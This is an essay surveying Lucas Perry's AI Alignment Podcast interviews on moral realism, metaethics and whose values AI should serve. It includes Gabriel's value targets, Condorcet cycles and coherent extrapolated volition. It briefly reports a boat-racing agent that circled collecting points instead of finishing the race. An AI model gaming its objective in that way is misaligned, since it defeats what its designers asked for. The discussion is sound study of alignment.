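# Lucas Perry's interview questions on moral truth, human values and the future with AI

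## Lucas Perry, his podcast and the questions he kept asking

Lucas Perry hosted the AI Alignment Podcast, a series of long interviews that the Future of Life Institute began in April 2018. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values, which includes deciding what those are. Perry interviewed many engineers, but he also repeatedly invited philosophers to discuss which goals are right. He asked all of them much the same questions: whether there are moral truths, whose values an AI should serve, how anyone should act while unsure about ethics, and what long-term future is worth aiming for.

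Perry came to these questions as a member of the institute's staff. Long Now Boston's *Lucas Perry*, an undated short biography, describes him as a project coordinator who had studied philosophy at Boston College, helped organise the Beneficial AI 2017 conference, worked on a nuclear weapons divestment campaign and made grants for AI safety research.

### The series, 2018 to 2022

The first guest was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, who appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). (The institute dates the episode 4 April on its main site and 25 April on its podcast site.) They discussed inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out what a person wants from what the person does. Perry's first question about the method was whether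 it amounted to descriptive ethics, meaning that it records what somebody values without judging whether they should value it.

Five later interviews contain most of the philosophy. The Future of Life Institute published three of them between August and October 2018, and the other two within sixteen days of each other in 2020:

- *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), 16 August. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, and David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, disagreed about whether the badness of suffering is an objective fact.
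- *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), 18 September. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to create the effective altruism movement, talked about how to make decisions, including decisions about AI, while unsure which moral view is right.
- *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), 18 October. Singer, a moral philosopher best known for his work on animals and global poverty, explained why he had come to believe in objective moral truths after decades of holding otherwise.
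- *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), 18 August. Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, discussed how people learn morality, whether machines could do the same, and what moral knowledge might consist in.
- *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), 3 September. Gabriel, a political theorist at the AI company DeepMind, talked about his paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* and how to choose values for AI among people who disagree.

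The gap in the middle was at least partly deliberate. When Perry introduced Singer, he said he hoped to do strategy and technical interviews next. His guests in 2019 included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Jan Leike.

The latest episode on the institute's list for the series is from 16 September 2020. Perry also hosted the institute's general podcast until 2022. *FLI September, 2020 Newsletter* (Yelizarova, 2020) listed the two separately. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (Future of Life Institute, 2022), released on 4 March, he told listeners that he was moving on as host and starting his own podcast about wisdom, philosophy, science and technology. That was probably his last episode, since Play Podcasts' online episode guide, *Future of Life Institute Podcast*, lists nothing more until October 2022. Gus Docker now hosts the institute's podcast.

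### Ethics on a deadline

Perry gave his fullest reason for interviewing philosophers at the start of his conversation with Tomasik and Pearce. People usually treat alignment as a technical problem, he said, and much of it is, but the technical work serves an end that is still undecided. AI safety aims to create "beneficial" intelligence, and what counts as beneficial is an ethical question. Even if engineers could build a machine that reliably pursued any aim they gave it, somebody would still have to choose the aim, and with a very powerful machine that choice would have enormous consequences. Perry said this is what people mean when they say that "we must do philosophy or ethics on a deadline".

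The deadline came from forecasts. Perry told Tomasik and Pearce that leading AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at about 50 per cent, though he did not name a survey. The figure reflects opinion in 2018 and is not a current forecast. By March 2022, when Perry interviewed the founders of the AI company Anthropic, Dario Amodei was describing models that were already more capable than humans "in some narrow ways".

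Perry added a second reason when he introduced Singer. He had found moral philosophy "rather neglected" in discussions of alignment, which were mostly about strategy and engineering, and he thought both already involve ethical decisions. An engineer who combines many users' preferences has to decide how much each user's preferences count, and one who wants a machine to serve a wiser version of its user has to decide what would make that user wiser. Strategists also aim at some outcome, and in Perry's view their aims involve values whether or not they state them.

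Several guests doubted the deadline. Pearce pointed to surgical anaesthesia, which was controversial for about fifteen years after doctors introduced it in the mid-nineteenth century. Almost everyone then accepted it, without anyone having to settle the nature of value first. Perry partly agreed, saying that some ethical questions have a much later deadline, or no definite one. But anaesthesia is a favourable case, because the patient who bears the pain also wants it gone. Perry had earlier mentioned people who value suffering for what it teaches or for its religious meaning. They are a harder case, because an AI that set out to abolish suffering would affect them too.

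Tomasik expected ordinary economic and political forces to decide more than 90 per cent of what happens with AI, whatever philosophers had worked out by then. Perry replied that he tended to be more optimistic about how much careful thinking could change. A month later, MacAskill said that fast progress in AI might force people to ask sooner where society ought to be heading, but that they would need an answer even if AI took another thousand years. He preferred to postpone answering through what he calls the long reflection, a very long period for working out what is valuable before anyone acts on it at large scale.

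The replies are about how much of ethics has to be settled before someone picks a machine's aim, which Perry never claimed to know. They don't affect his starting point, which is that someone has to pick that aim.

### The vocabulary of the interviews

Philosophers usually divide ethics into three branches. Applied ethics is the study of particular kinds of case, and Perry's example was whether it is acceptable to raise animals in factory farms for meat. Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right and what is good in general. Suppose someone could help three strangers by breaking a promise to a friend. A utilitarian would ask only which choice produces more wellbeing, while a follower of Immanuel Kant would treat keeping the promise as a duty in its own right. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are, whether any are true and how anyone could know them. Two colleagues arguing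 about whether eating meat is wrong move into metaethics when one of them asks whether there is any fact for them to be right about.

The main split in metaethics is between moral realists and moral anti-realists. If a man cheats an elderly neighbour out of her savings, a realist thinks it is true that he acted wrongly, and that it would stay true even if the whole town approved. Several of Perry's guests call this view "objectivism". An anti-realist may condemn the man just as fiercely, but thinks that there are no such truths and that morality rests on people's attitudes, choices or conventions.

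Emotivism is the anti-realist view that moral statements express feelings and do not state facts. A football supporter who boos the referee has said nothing true or false, and emotivists think the same is true of a supporter who shouts that the decision was unfair. Singer recalled that emotivism was the dominant view among non-religious people when he began studying philosophy in the 1960s.

Error theorists, unlike emotivists, think that moral statements are meant to state facts, but that every positive one is false. Someone who rejects astrology thinks the same of statements like "Saturn brought you luck on Tuesday", which are real attempts to describe the world but false. MacAskill, who also calls the view nihilism, defined it so broadly that the error theorist rejects both moral claims and ordinary advice, such as that someone who wants a lot of money ought to become a banker.

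The is-ought gap comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. As Singer summarised it for Perry, writers describe how things are and then suddenly say what people ought to do, without explaining the step. "Smoking shortens your life" does not by itself imply "you ought to stop smoking". That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that you ought to look after your health. The gap matters for AI because a machine could record everything that people want and do, and its designers would still have to decide which of those wants it ought to serve.

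### The questions

One of Perry's questions was about coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where their wishes converge. The wording in the table is condensed.

| Question | Guests Perry raised it with |
|---|---|
| Are there moral truths, and how could anyone know them? | Tomasik, Pearce, MacAskill, Singer, Railton |
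| Does metaethics, or moral philosophy at all, matter in practice? | Tomasik, Pearce, MacAskill, Railton |
| Can facts about the world, such as facts about suffering, tell us what we ought to do? | MacAskill, Singer, Gabriel |
| Do preferences matter in themselves, or only pleasant and unpleasant experiences? | Tomasik, Pearce, MacAskill, Singer |
| Should an AI learn people's values from observation, or reason about ethics itself? | Pearce, MacAskill, Railton |
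| Whose preferences should an AI follow when people disagree? | Hadfield-Menell, Tomasik, Pearce, MacAskill, Gabriel |
| Is coherent extrapolated volition the right target? | Tomasik, MacAskill |
| How should AI developers proceed while unsure about ethics? | Tomasik, Pearce, MacAskill |
| What future should humanity aim for, and should it reflect for a long time first? | MacAskill, Railton, Gabriel, Daniela and Dario Amodei |

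Perry kept raising the question about moral truth after the alignment series ended. Play Podcasts' episode guide lists it among the topics of his conversations with the AI researcher Rohin Shah in November 2021 and the philosopher David Chalmers in January 2022.

Perry told Tomasik and Pearce that his own view was somewhere between theirs, and that he hoped moral realism was true because it would make alignment "way less messy". He was wary of that hope. He told MacAskill that people like to give their values a special standing in the universe, and that he had to watch for the habit in himself.

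### How ideas passed from guest to guest

Perry kept his questions fairly constant, so he could try one guest's ideas on another. He did this early on with suffering risks, which are possible futures with far more suffering than Earth has ever seen. His second episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), covered these risks, and two months later he cited Sotala's paper to Tomasik and Pearce. He suggested that people with many different moral outlooks could agree on preventing such futures.

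The clearest case is Pearce's claim that pleasure and pain reveal a scale of value that is part of the universe. Perry had pressed Pearce on it and was not quite persuaded. A month later, in the institute's next episode, he described the claim to MacAskill, admitted that he did not fully understand it, and asked what it could mean. MacAskill said that he and Pearce seemed to have quite similar views, then defended the position from a different starting point. Perry said the earlier conversation had left him feeling "quite depressed and nihilistic" and that this one was cheering him up.

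In his interview with the institute, Singer named Railton as a well-known defender of naturalism, roughly the view that moral facts are part of the natural world that science studies. He also described a published exchange in which the views of Railton and the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit had moved closer together. Nearly two years later, Perry had Railton on the podcast. He opened by reminding listeners of what Singer had said, and set aside the second half of the episode to compare Railton's views with Singer's and Parfit's.

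Perry also returned to the is-ought gap. He had asked Singer whether a complete description of the world, including what suffering is like, might be enough to show that suffering ought to be reduced. Singer said this sounded like the writer Sam Harris, who argues in *The Moral Landscape* that science can yield moral conclusions. In 2020 Perry asked Gabriel whether an AI designer could use something like Harris's starting assumption, that we should avoid the worst possible misery for everyone, to get from facts to values.

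Perry was already using Gabriel's vocabulary in the institute's interview with Railton, sixteen days before the Gabriel episode appeared. He offered Railton a choice between two approaches to alignment. If there is "one true moral theory", people could try to discover it, or build a machine that discovers it, and then align AI to it. If there is no such theory, or nobody should count on finding it, people would need a procedure for choosing values that those with different moral views could broadly accept. Perry told Railton that he had taken the phrase from Gabriel, who would be on the podcast soon.

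## Whether moral truth exists, and what that would change for AI

Pearce, MacAskill, Singer and Railton all defended some form of moral realism in their interviews with Perry, though MacAskill gave error theory a 50% chance and favoured realism among the alternatives. Pearce and MacAskill argued from what pain is like, Singer from reason, and Railton from how people already correct one another's moral opinions. Each argument implies a different account of what an AI would need in order to find out what is right.

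### The argument from experience

Pearce's version, in the Future of Life Institute's August 2018 episode, goes roughly like this:

1. Someone in agony cannot seriously wonder whether it is bad for them. The badness is part of what agony is like.
2. Experiences are real features of the physical world. Redness depends on minds, but minds are part of nature, so it is a fact about nature that somebody is seeing red.
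3. The badness of agony is therefore a real feature of the world too. Pearce thought that a person's being in agony was as objective a fact as the mass of an electron.
4. A bystander who sees nothing bad in it is missing something. If he could feel the agony himself, he would understand why it is bad.

Pearce thought that people can still ask whether slavery and child abuse, however abhorrent, are really bad, but that nobody can ask this about their own agony.

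MacAskill argued for the same conclusion by answering a well-known objection to it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had argued that objective values would be so strange that people should assume they don't exist. In his Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill asked Perry to imagine a robot scientist that has no experiences and has written a complete book of the world. When told that it has left out consciousness, the robot replies that it would be insane to believe that some bits of matter have a first-person feel. Its reply is sensible given what it knows, but wrong. People know by introspection that they are conscious, and MacAskill thinks they know in the same way that some experiences are bad. He gave the example of ripping off a fingernail. Perry agreed that this would be bad, and MacAskill said he was perhaps more confident of that than of having hands.

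The robot example is a good answer to Mackie because it shows that strangeness alone is a poor reason to reject something. It gives less support to the claim that introspection reveals badness as well as pain. MacAskill also hedged at an important point, saying that pain is bad, "or at least pain is bad for me". It takes a further step to conclude that anyone else has a reason to act, and several of the objections are to that step.

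Tomasik first objected that value, as Pearce describes it, still depends on minds. Even a mind that felt all the suffering in the universe would only be making its own judgement that suffering is bad, and philosophers usually define objective value as independent of any such judgement. Pearce replied that minds are objective features of the world. Tomasik allowed that they might just be using different definitions, which probably does explain part of the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* quotes the philosopher Crispin Wright's remark that someone who declares herself a realist has probably done "little more than to clear her throat", meaning that she still has to explain what she takes realism to be.

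They also disagreed, in a way no definition would settle, about whether feeling another person's agony would make anyone want to stop it. Tomasik said in the Future of Life Institute interview that it depends on how the brain is wired. If one person's suffering neurons were connected to another person's pleasure neurons, the second person would call the suffering good. Pearce pointed to mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel on their own bodies what they see happening to others and can't enjoy watching somebody stub a toe. Tomasik answered that their motivational wiring could be reversed too. He added that a psychopath might predict another person's behaviour correctly and still not care. Pearce thought the psychopath's understanding must be defective. Tomasik suspected that Pearce was counting the right motivation as part of accurate understanding. If so, Pearce's fourth step is true by definition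 and wouldn't help an AI designer predict how an unusually built mind would behave.

Perry then asked Pearce to imagine a mind that is devoted to maximising suffering, including its own, and will never change. Pearce struggled to conceive of it, but Tomasik found it easy enough. He reasoned that people go out in the cold although it hurts, so the part of them that feels pain is separate from the part that decides what to do. A mind could therefore have a deciding part that sought out pain for the feeling part. Such creatures would do badly under natural selection, which would explain why we never meet one. Pearce said he agreed, which looks like a large concession. He can still maintain that agony would be bad for such a mind, but he can no longer say that feeling agony guarantees wanting less of it.

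Perry raised the same hypothetical mind with Sam Harris in the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most* (2020). Harris held that if the word "bad" means anything, it applies to the worst possible misery for everyone, and that nobody needs a further "ought". Perry described a mind whose goal is purely computational, so it can achieve the goal while feeling only misery. Harris replied that a conscious being whose deepest aims were being met would not be in the worst possible misery. He compared it to a climber on Everest, who is in pain for most of the ascent but may still call it the best thing they ever did. Perry didn't press the point, but Harris's reply works only if success always brings some felt satisfaction, and the mind Perry described feels none.

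Perry also suspected that goodness and badness might be an "evolutionary fiction". Animals that treat injury as terrible will tend to survive, whether or not injury is bad in any deeper sense. MacAskill called this a good argument and said that it should give people some confidence that nothing matters. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an online essay, offers realists a more direct reply. Following Bramble (2017), it argues that creatures need to want to avoid pain in order to survive, but they don't need to believe that the world would be better without their suffering. A commenter objected that this belief is useful too, because people who think their own suffering matters are better at persuading others to help. That is plausible, but it only suggests how the belief could have spread.

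Singer is a realist, but he thought this kind of argument left out a step. He told Perry that you can describe suffering completely without having said that anyone ought to reduce it. He was willing to accept that a person who reflects on what suffering is can see it as self-evident that we ought to reduce it, but that conclusion then rests on self-evidence rather than on the description. Gabriel made a related point in his Future of Life Institute interview. "Pain is bad" is already a claim about value, so it is a strong reply to a nihilist, but it doesn't derive values from bare facts. Pearce and MacAskill could accept all of this and still be right that pain is bad, but they wouldn't have answered Hume's objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is".

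### The argument from reason

Singer came to realism slowly. He began as an emotivist, then studied at Oxford under R. M. Hare, who thought moral judgements are a kind of command, like "shut the door", except that whoever makes one must accept it in every relevantly similar case, whoever the people are. A man who says you should be his slave must also accept that he should be yours if your positions were reversed. Singer liked this view because it gave people something to argue about and, in practice, made them take everyone's interests into account.

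Singer was never quite comfortable with Hare's theory, as he explained in his Future of Life Institute interview. Hare said the rule came from the meaning of words like "ought", so a selfish person could stop using those words and talk about his own interests instead, and Hare could not call him irrational. Singer wanted the rule to be a requirement of reason, which Hare's theory did not allow. Conversations with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and drafts of Parfit's *On What Matters*, eventually persuaded Singer that Hare had been wrong to dismiss objective moral truth.

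He found his starting points in the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who had proposed a few moral axioms:

- No moment of a person's life matters more than another just because of when it comes. Uncertainty is a reason to discount the future, but mere distance in time is not.
- If an act is right for one person, it is right for anyone in the same circumstances.
- One individual's interests are no more important than the similar interests of another.

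Singer thinks that people can see these claims to be true by reflecting on them, as they can with logic and mathematics. For years he resisted the comparison because he suspected that mathematical truths are true only by definition, but he came to doubt that. Mathematical truths seem to give us real knowledge that we don't get by observing the world, and if mathematics has truths like that, ethics could too. He thinks of moral truths as something like conclusions that any sufficiently rational being could reach, including aliens with a quite different evolutionary history, rather than as objects floating in space.

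Singer's positive evidence for moral truth comes from *The Point of View of the Universe*, which he wrote with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. Evolution explains many moral beliefs, and the explanation sometimes gives us a reason to distrust them. Singer's example was work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which people condemn sex between adult siblings even in a story where nothing bad comes of it, and then search for reasons. But giving complete strangers' interests equal weight seems bad for a creature's chances of surviving and reproducing, so we would not expect evolution to have produced a belief in it. Thinkers in separate cultures and periods have arrived at something like that belief anyway, and Singer thinks the best explanation is that they saw it by reason. In his view, people evolved the ability to reason because it helped them solve everyday problems, and they then used it to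 reach other truths, as they did in higher mathematics.

Perry objected that when something strikes him as self-evident, all he can find on inspection is a feeling that it is true, and evolution may have put the feeling there. Singer replied that you can test such a belief by trying to deny it, discussing it with others and looking for biases that would explain why you hold it. He argued that whatever you still cannot deny after that has a good claim to be true. He admitted that he could be mistaken and said he could take the argument no further.

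That test can rule out some bad intuitions, but it can't show that the remaining ones are true, because a bias that everybody shares would pass. The weak point in Singer's argument is probably the claim that only reason explains the convergence. Railton's interview suggests another explanation. He said that infants keep track of which adults are helpful or competent towards other people as well as towards themselves, because this helps them decide whom to learn from. If a point of view not centred on oneself is useful that early, impartial ideas might grow out of ordinary social learning. Perry's closing remarks in the Future of Life Institute episode also count against Singer's view. What struck him most about moral philosophy was how much people still disagreed after thinking long and hard about it.

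### The argument from practice

Railton thinks moral sceptics ask for too much. In his Future of Life Institute interview, he said he couldn't prove that he knew anything at all, because any proof would have to start from something he already knew. But he can point to working methods of criticising factual beliefs, which have given us science and technology. People also have working methods of criticising moral beliefs, and they use them to correct their opinions and settle conflicts. Railton sees no more reason to start from scepticism in ethics than in factual inquiry.

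One of Railton's examples was attitudes to homosexuality. When he was growing up, being known as gay could destroy a person's social standing, and people held all kinds of beliefs about what gay people were like. Then, in the 1990s, many gay people came out, and heterosexuals found that some of the friends and colleagues they admired were gay. Railton said that heterosexuals had been "operating on a bad dataset".

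Railton pointed out that pragmatists and Kantians could accept much of this without being realists in his sense. His own realism adds an account of what value is. Nothing would be good or bad in a universe of rocks, because nothing matters to a rock. Value exists only where there are creatures to whom things matter, and people can investigate it. Railton once sat on a committee that looked into animal research, and he saw that veterinarians had learned a good deal about what matters to rats, such as company, exercise and building nests.

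Perry said it felt "weird" to call this moral realism, because it makes no strong claim about the basic structure of the universe. Railton answered that physics has no concept of an organism, yet biologists are realists about organisms because some physical systems really do reproduce and evolve. Perry wondered whether "organism" was just a convenient fiction laid over particle physics. Railton replied that silicon creatures would follow the same laws of population as carbon ones, so biology picks out something real that a list of particles would leave out.

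The comparison supports the claim that things can be good or bad for a creature, but gives less support to the claim that anyone else ought to care. Railton treats impartiality as a feature of moral thinking, but a selfish person could decline to think morally. Singer raised the same objection to Hare. Railton similarly admitted that if somebody preferred a rival concept, "calue", to value, he couldn't prove that they shouldn't use it.

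### Tomasik's anti-realism

Tomasik gave the fullest defence of anti-realism in the interviews. He told the Future of Life Institute that he puts suffering first because of how it feels to suffer intensely and to see others suffer. He thinks moral statements work rather like swear words, expressing strong feelings and stirring them up in other people. To him, "Suffering is bad" differs from "I like ice cream" only in feeling deeper. He argues that adding moral truths to the world would make it more complicated without explaining anything. He says the same about mathematical truths, which he regards as useful fictions, so Singer's comparison with mathematics doesn't persuade him.

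Pearce found this troubling. He accepted that his support for Manchester United was arbitrary, and asked whether opposing suffering was any different. Tomasik said that it feels very different, because a person's whole being is behind it, but that metaphysically the two are the same. Tomasik still believes in moral progress of a kind. In his view, a person makes progress when their values change in ways they approve of beforehand, like someone choosing which updates to install on a computer.

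Tomasik said that if an objective moral truth required everyone to torture as many squirrels as possible, he would ignore it. His ethics comes from empathy, and he didn't see what an abstract fact had to do with what he cares about. A realist can answer that the moral truth would never require such a thing. But if the realist's reason is that torturing squirrels is obviously wrong, the realist seems to be relying on the same reactions as Tomasik, and they disagree about whether those reactions are evidence of a moral truth.

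*Morality Is Objective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different argument against positions like Tomasik's. It argues that if people have a reason to prevent their own suffering regardless of what they care about, then suffering is bad, which also gives them a moral reason to prevent it. Tomasik would reject the premise that people have such a reason. *Contra Bentham's Bulldog on Moral Realism* argues that an anti-realist who rejects this premise can still call torturing oneself irrational.

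### Reasoning machines and the moral oracle

Perry thought that whether moral truth exists could affect how people build AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview with MacAskill, he distinguished between a machine that infers what people value from their behaviour, books and films, and one that works out what is right by reasoning as a philosopher does. He inferred that moral realism favours the second approach. After that interview, he said that if Singer is right, a system trained on human data would learn only where "semi-rational" people tend to agree. That might be enough for a while, but a fully autonomous system would need something more robust, and a fully rational one might discover the moral axioms for itself.

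This fits Singer's realism best, since he thinks moral knowledge comes from reason, but it doesn't follow from realism in general. MacAskill thinks people learn what is valuable largely by having experiences, so a machine that could reason but not feel might lack the main evidence. Railton expects moral knowledge to come from learning and criticism, much as children acquire it, which makes Perry's distinction less clear.

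Pearce, the most committed realist of the four, was the most doubtful about machines. He does not believe that an ordinary digital computer can combine many small processes into one unified experience. He argued that if everyone in the United States exchanged signals at enormous speed, the population would not become a single mind that feels things, and he sees no reason why a computer would. In his view, such a machine could never feel pleasure or pain, so it could never understand value. It might fill the universe with bliss or misery without understanding what it had done. Perry suggested that a machine without feelings could still be set off in the right direction, and Pearce agreed, but people would then have to choose that direction rather than rely on the machine to discover it. Tomasik rejected Pearce's premise about computers because he thinks they can do much the same processing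 as brains.

Tomasik warned that some realists' plans for AI will produce the wrong outcomes if there is no moral truth. These realists assume that a superintelligent AI would find the moral truth by itself, or that its builders need only program it to care about that truth once it finds it. If there is no such truth, he said, someone still has to do the hard work of giving the machine human values. Relying on an AI to find the moral truth by itself is unsafe even if realism is true, because knowing what is right would not make a machine do it. Singer imagined rational aliens who understand why human interests count but eat people anyway because they like the taste.

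In his closing remarks on the Singer episode, Perry asked whether people could trust a "moral oracle", a machine that discovered moral truths and acted on them, and what explanation would ever satisfy them. The problem is especially awkward on Singer's view. A mathematician can check a machine's proof line by line, but the check takes the axioms for granted, and in ethics people disagree about the axioms. If the oracle produced a new axiom that nobody else could see to be true, people would have no independent way to test it. Gabriel was also unsure how anyone could know they had found the true moral theory, since many people in history have been certain they had and gone on to do terrible things.

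MacAskill would not hand over the decision either, despite his sympathy for realism. He said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell very capable AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them offer arguments and leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He worried more that people would assume there is no moral truth to discover. They might then build machines to maximise the wrong thing and never think to check.

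Railton gave the most useful answer to whether this matters for AI. He told Perry in the Future of Life Institute interview that a decent ethics for AI has to allow for correction. If value is only a matter of opinion, the obvious plan is to poll people and build in the average view, but that view has changed enormously in 300 years, partly for the better, and today's surely contains mistakes as well. Designers therefore need some idea of what counts as correcting a moral view, which is a question in metaethics. He did not think they had to settle all of metaethics first. Statisticians disagree about what makes evidence good, but engineers still build robots that learn about their surroundings by using methods that work tolerably well on any of the main theories, and Railton wanted similar methods for ethics.

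An anti-realist can agree with most of this. Tomasik also wants people's values to improve with knowledge and thought, by standards they choose. He and Railton would disagree about a machine that had consistent values, approved of them on reflection and wanted to torture squirrels. Railton could say that the machine had made a mistake, while Tomasik could only say that he would want to stop it.

### Where Perry stood

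Perry wavered between Tomasik's position and Pearce's. When he was "feeling less nihilistic about morality", he said, he could accept that agony is bad by its very nature. At other times he was drawn to the picture he associated with Tomasik, in which stars formed, a planet produced people, and morality developed to manage relations between "angry mean primates like ourselves". But he couldn't reconcile that picture with how real and bad suffering seems to whoever is suffering. Tomasik saw no conflict, because anti-realists feel the same way about suffering.

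By June 2020 Perry had perhaps moved a little towards realism. He told Harris in their Future of Life Institute conversation that he was willing to call the worst possible misery for everyone objectively bad, "if bad means anything". He still didn't understand how that could establish what every possible mind should do.

Perry's hope that realism is true was partly practical. He expected economic and military power to determine what AI was for if Tomasik was right and people's values never converged, whereas there would be an answer for people to find if Pearce was right. This gave Perry a reason to want realism to be true, but no evidence that it is. He acknowledged this in the Future of Life Institute episode, saying that the wish might be merely his preference, or "simply wrong, or confused".

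## Whose values an AI should serve

In his Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill divided AI alignment into three problems:

- The control problem is getting an AI to do what its user wants. Someone who asks for a clean room does not want the cat in the bin.
- The human values problem is serving what a whole society wants, although its members want different things.
- What he called the "actual alignment problem" is finding out what is right, and so where society ought to be heading.

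Perry wasn't sure that the control problem could be separated from questions about values, since a machine has to learn a lot about what its user cares about to avoid mistakes such as killing the cat. MacAskill agreed that there was a large grey area, but he was more concerned with distinguishing what people want from what is right. He said that people new to philosophy often treat these as the same question. If people had done so a few hundred years ago, he suggested, the result would have been "the white man's alignment problem", because the people asking what "we" want would have meant white men.

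The society in this example leaves most people out, and the people it does count want terrible things. Counting everyone would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second, because a majority can also want something terrible, so MacAskill needs a separate question about what is right.

### From instructions to values

Even with a single user, it isn't obvious what an AI should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six options. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel used a film recommender to show that the choice matters even for everyday software.

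The simplest target for an AI is its user's instructions, but following them literally can produce results the user didn't want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got exactly that. Engineers trained a program to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

An AI that follows the user's intentions would avoid this, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to put a lot of work into building one. But people sometimes intend foolish and cruel things, and an intention is only a partly filled-in plan. A fast machine will soon face choices that its user never thought about, and then it needs some other guide.

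An AI could perhaps fill the gaps by learning people's revealed preferences from what they do. A film recommender built this way would keep recommending fun, low-quality films as long as the viewer kept watching them. In MacAskill's example, a man robs a shop every morning and spends the money on heroin, so a friend who went only by his behaviour would buy him heroin as a present.

Inferring people's goals from their behaviour is also technically difficult, because many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts. Everyday behaviour also reveals little about what people would want in an emergency. Gabriel borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had very little often learn to want very little. An AI that gave them only what they seemed to want would help keep them poor.

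The next option is for an AI to aim at what people would want if they were informed and rational. A viewer might wish to be more highbrow, for example, so a film recommender would include some art-house films. Gabriel's objection comes from Hume, who thought that a fully informed and rational person could still want almost anything, including something very destructive. Many philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as devoting your life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals it rules out.

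People disagree less about what is in someone's interests. Most accept that health, safety, education and friendship make a life go better, and a recommender built on these interests might suggest programmes that teach cooking. But stealing can be in a person's interest, and punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot might be in a whole society's interest. Somebody also has to decide whose interests count. In the interview, Perry suggested including the wellbeing of all sentient creatures. Gabriel welcomed this, but pointed out that someone would still have to decide how to distribute wellbeing, how to treat future generations and whether nature matters in itself.

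Those are questions about values, the last of Gabriel's targets. A recommender aimed at values might show films about factory farming or climate change to improve the viewer's moral judgement. Gabriel likes this target partly because moral principles can combine the others. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, would let people direct an AI as they wished unless they used it to harm someone else.

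Gabriel's examples show why each simpler target sometimes fails, but not that every machine should try to improve its user. Perry was enthusiastic about an "enlightened version of YouTube" that would help people become who they always wished they could be. But a tired viewer who wants a comedy could reasonably complain if the service kept choosing documentaries about slaughterhouses. The harm principle suggests a more modest arrangement, in which the user decides what the machine does within limits set by values.

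### Adding up what people want

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observed that most technical discussion of alignment involves one person and one machine. With more people, someone has to combine their wishes, and rankings alone may not be enough. Suppose three flatmates are choosing a film:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Comedy | Thriller | Western |
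| Ben | Thriller | Western | Comedy |
| Cat | Western | Comedy | Thriller |

Two of the three prefer the comedy to the thriller, two prefer the thriller to the western, and two prefer the western to the comedy. Whichever film they pick, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. As Gabriel notes, Kenneth Arrow and later theorists proved that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must violate some condition that seems quite mild.

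MacAskill would add up how strongly people want things, which avoids the cycle. But this requires comparing how strongly different people feel. If he prefers tea and Perry prefers coffee, their choices don't show who cares more. MacAskill thought such comparisons were possible and that other facts about behaviour might help. People would also have a reason to exaggerate. He told the Future of Life Institute that under basically any voting system, somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting what they want.

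Even with honest and comparable answers, the largest total isn't obviously best. MacAskill defended maximizing the total by asking what rules a rational, self-interested person would choose without knowing who they would be. If they had an equal chance of being any of *n* people, with levels of wellbeing *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, their expected wellbeing would be (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. For a fixed number of people, that is highest when the total is highest.

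The philosopher John Rawls made a similar thought experiment famous as the "veil of ignorance", but he used it to argue for giving priority to whoever is worst off. Suppose one AI policy would leave three people with 10, 10 and 1 units of wellbeing, and another would leave each with 6. MacAskill's chooser takes the first policy, because its total is 21 rather than 18. A chooser who mainly fears ending up with 1 takes the second. Both are impartial because they don't know who they will be, but they still have to decide how much risk to take.

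### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wanted an AI to work from people's improved wishes rather than their present ones. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, had longer to think and were more the person he wishes he were. If Fred wants to kill Steve but would be horrified by the idea once his hatred had faded, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

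The AI would work this out for everybody, including how people would change one another's minds, and act where the results agreed. Yudkowsky meant the strength and clarity of a preference to count as well as the number of people who held it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it would leave the options open where people's wishes diverged.

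Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this while writing, and by the end he considered the rules about agreement optional. He came to see CEV as only a first step, used to find out what procedure people's improved selves would want, which could then replace it. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

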